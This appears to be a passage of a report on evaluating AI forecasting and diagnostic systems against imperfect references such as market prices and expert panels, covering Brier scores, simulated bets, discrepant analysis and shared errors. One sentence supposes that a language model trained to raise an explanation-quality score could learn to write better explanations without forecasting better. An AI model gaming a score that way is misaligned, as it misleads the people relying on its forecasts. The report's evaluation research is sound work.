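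*AIA Forecaster* reports Brier scores rather than nats. If the blend's probabilities were right, its Brier improvement of 0.005 on heavily traded markets converts roughly to at least 0.01 nats, ten times the Vaticinus estimate. Both results can be true, because Vaticinus Research mostly studied ForecastBench's own runs, in which models answered fixed prompts without searching for themselves. Systems from outside teams, some of which searched the web, averaged 0.004 nats, though nearly all of that came from a single round.

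The figure for superforecasters is much less certain than the one for models. It comes from 23 people who answered 56 questions between them in one round. Their advantage over the models was 0.087 nats (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.177). They had nine days to research their answers. Some of their advantage may have come from correcting well-known biases in market prices, which a simple formula could also do.

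This measure of added information is also too noisy to rank individual systems unless it uses far more questions. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half, the two halves' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores.

### Three checks on forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues ran their models with and without the existing forecast as an input. Including it improved the models' own Brier scores from 0.102 to 0.098 but roughly halved their contribution to a blended forecast. A developer selecting for accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the version that contributed less to the blend.

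This method requires running every question a second time, and filtering some search results if the system can search the web. Tao and colleagues had to withhold 6.5% of search results because they revealed the market price. Hiding the price also doesn't measure how well the system would work in practice, where it could look up the price. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market, and its Brier score improved by 0.018.

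An evaluator who has stored the consensus forecasts can score them against the outcomes with little extra work, as Dominus did for ForecastBench, and report the result as the score for copying the consensus. Readers can then see whether a system did better than a copy. The weakness is that a system can do worse than a copy and still provide useful information, like the one that answered 90% and 30%.

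**Scoring disagreements separately.** If a system and the consensus give the same probability, the question can't affect the difference between their scores. An evaluator can therefore score only the questions where they differ by, say, 10 percentage points or more, provided the evaluator sets the threshold before seeing the results. This leaves fewer questions, so the results are noisier for any particular kind of disagreement.

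Counting how often a system beats the market would be misleading. If the market's forecast of 85% is correct, a system that always forecasts 95% will beat it 85% of the time, despite having a worse expected Brier score.

Tao and colleagues tested the models' disagreements with the market by simulating bets. Whenever a model differed from the market by more than 5 points, they bet a dollar on the side the model favoured. If they sold at the next forecast, usually two days later, the bets lost money for all four models, between 11 and 14 cents per dollar after trading costs. Prices tended to move further from the models' forecasts. If they held the bets until the questions settled, the losses were 4 to 6 cents per dollar, which could have been luck.

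Price movements give an evaluator some evidence within days. But the later price is just another reference, and a system that is right long before the price moves would fail this test.

### Asking new experts to review disputed cases

When the reference is a panel's verdict, an evaluator can ask new experts to judge the disputed cases without telling them which answer is the AI system's. On a yes/no question, exactly one side of each dispute is right. If the system is right in 60% of disputes, about 96 reviews give an even chance of a statistically significant result. This mainly takes the experts' time.

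Medical researchers call a version of this *discrepant analysis*. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that if a new test and an imperfect reference agree, researchers assume both are right, and if they disagree, researchers use a third test to decide between them. Draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical regulator, called this method inadequate on its own for judging a new test, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

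Nobody looks for errors that the system and the panel share. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 scans but are both wrong on 60 of those, and the system is right on 55 of the 100 disputed scans.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy after reviewing only disputes |
|---|---|---|
| System | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Panel | 88.5% | 94.5% |

Even with perfect reviewers, both figures are six points too high, but the system's one-point lead is correct because shared errors affect both equally. Reviewing only the disputes can therefore show whether the system is better than the panel, but not how accurate it is.

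An evaluator who compares several systems should review every case where any of them disagrees with the panel. If reviewers look only at the cases where system A disagrees, A gets credit for correcting the panel, while system B's correct dissents stay marked as mistakes.

To estimate the shared errors, the evaluator can also have the experts review a random sample of the agreed cases. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a method for analysing the results and credits the idea to Meier (1998). If the experts review 150 of the 900 agreed scans and find 10 errors, the best estimate is 60 shared errors among the 900, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 100. The sample raises the number of reviews from 100 to 250. Because the experts will have checked a larger share of the disputed cases than of the agreed ones, the evaluator also has to correct for that difference.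 Arifin and Yusof (2025) provide a tutorial on such corrections in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

New experts can still repeat the panel's mistakes. If they do so in 20 of the 55 disputes where the system is right, and make no other errors, they will side with the panel in 65 of the 100 disputes, and the system will look worse than the panel even though it was right more often. Reviewers who trained elsewhere, or who have a later scan, are less likely to repeat those mistakes.

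Letting reviewers read each side's reasons can also help them notice something the panel missed. But an AI system's writing style may reveal which reasons are its own, so someone should first put both sets into the same format.

### When nobody will ever learn the outcome

Without outcomes, an evaluator can sometimes put limits on a system's accuracy. Suppose earlier checks showed that a panel is right 85% of the time, and a system agrees with it on 90% of yes/no cases. The system's accuracy is then between 75%, if it is wrong in every disagreement, and 95%, if the panel is. Narrowing this range requires knowing something about how often the two make the same mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes this kind of approach to COVID-19 antigen tests.

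Similar questions with known outcomes can show whether agreement is a useful guide to accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* compared versions of its system with and without web search on 1,750 open market questions, using squared distance from the market price. The version with search was closer, at 0.052 against 0.091. It was also more accurate on 64 questions that had since closed, with a Brier score of 0.100 against 0.361. Agreement with the market gave the correct ranking here, but the gap in accuracy was very large, and the researchers acknowledge that a perfect forecaster would not match the price. This check is much weaker for systems that are close in accuracy. Proxy and reciprocal scoring have the same limitation, because they also depend on the reference being unbiased.

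Some disagreements depend on a fact that a reviewer can check immediately. One of Tao and colleagues' questions was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three models that had read about the limits still gave chances between 43% and 60%, while the market's estimate was 6%. A reviewer could have seen before the week ended that the models were too confident.

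In another case, the models were right to disagree with the market about whether a release would get an average review score above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after it came out, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. Checking those scores would have settled most of the dispute. But reading the evidence takes time for every question, and it doesn't help when two sides accept the same facts but weigh them differently.

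Evaluators can also check whether a system's answers fit together. If it gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and the only rival 40%, at least one answer is wrong. This check is easy to automate, but a system can pass it with bad answers, for example by giving both candidates a 50% chance in every election.

Forecasters' written explanations may also help tell correct dissent from error. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines 60 ratings of a forecaster's explanation into one quality score and tests that score against the forecaster's accuracy. Such a score could help decide which dissents deserve a closer look. Training a language model to raise its score would be risky, because the model could learn to write better explanations without making better forecasts.

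An evaluator shouldn't count disputes that reviewers can't decide as the system's mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 disputes, reviewers side with the system on 30 and with the panel on 40, and can't decide the other 30. If the reviewers' decisions are correct, the system was right in 30 to 60 of the disputes, so the evaluator can't yet tell whether the system or the panel was right more often.
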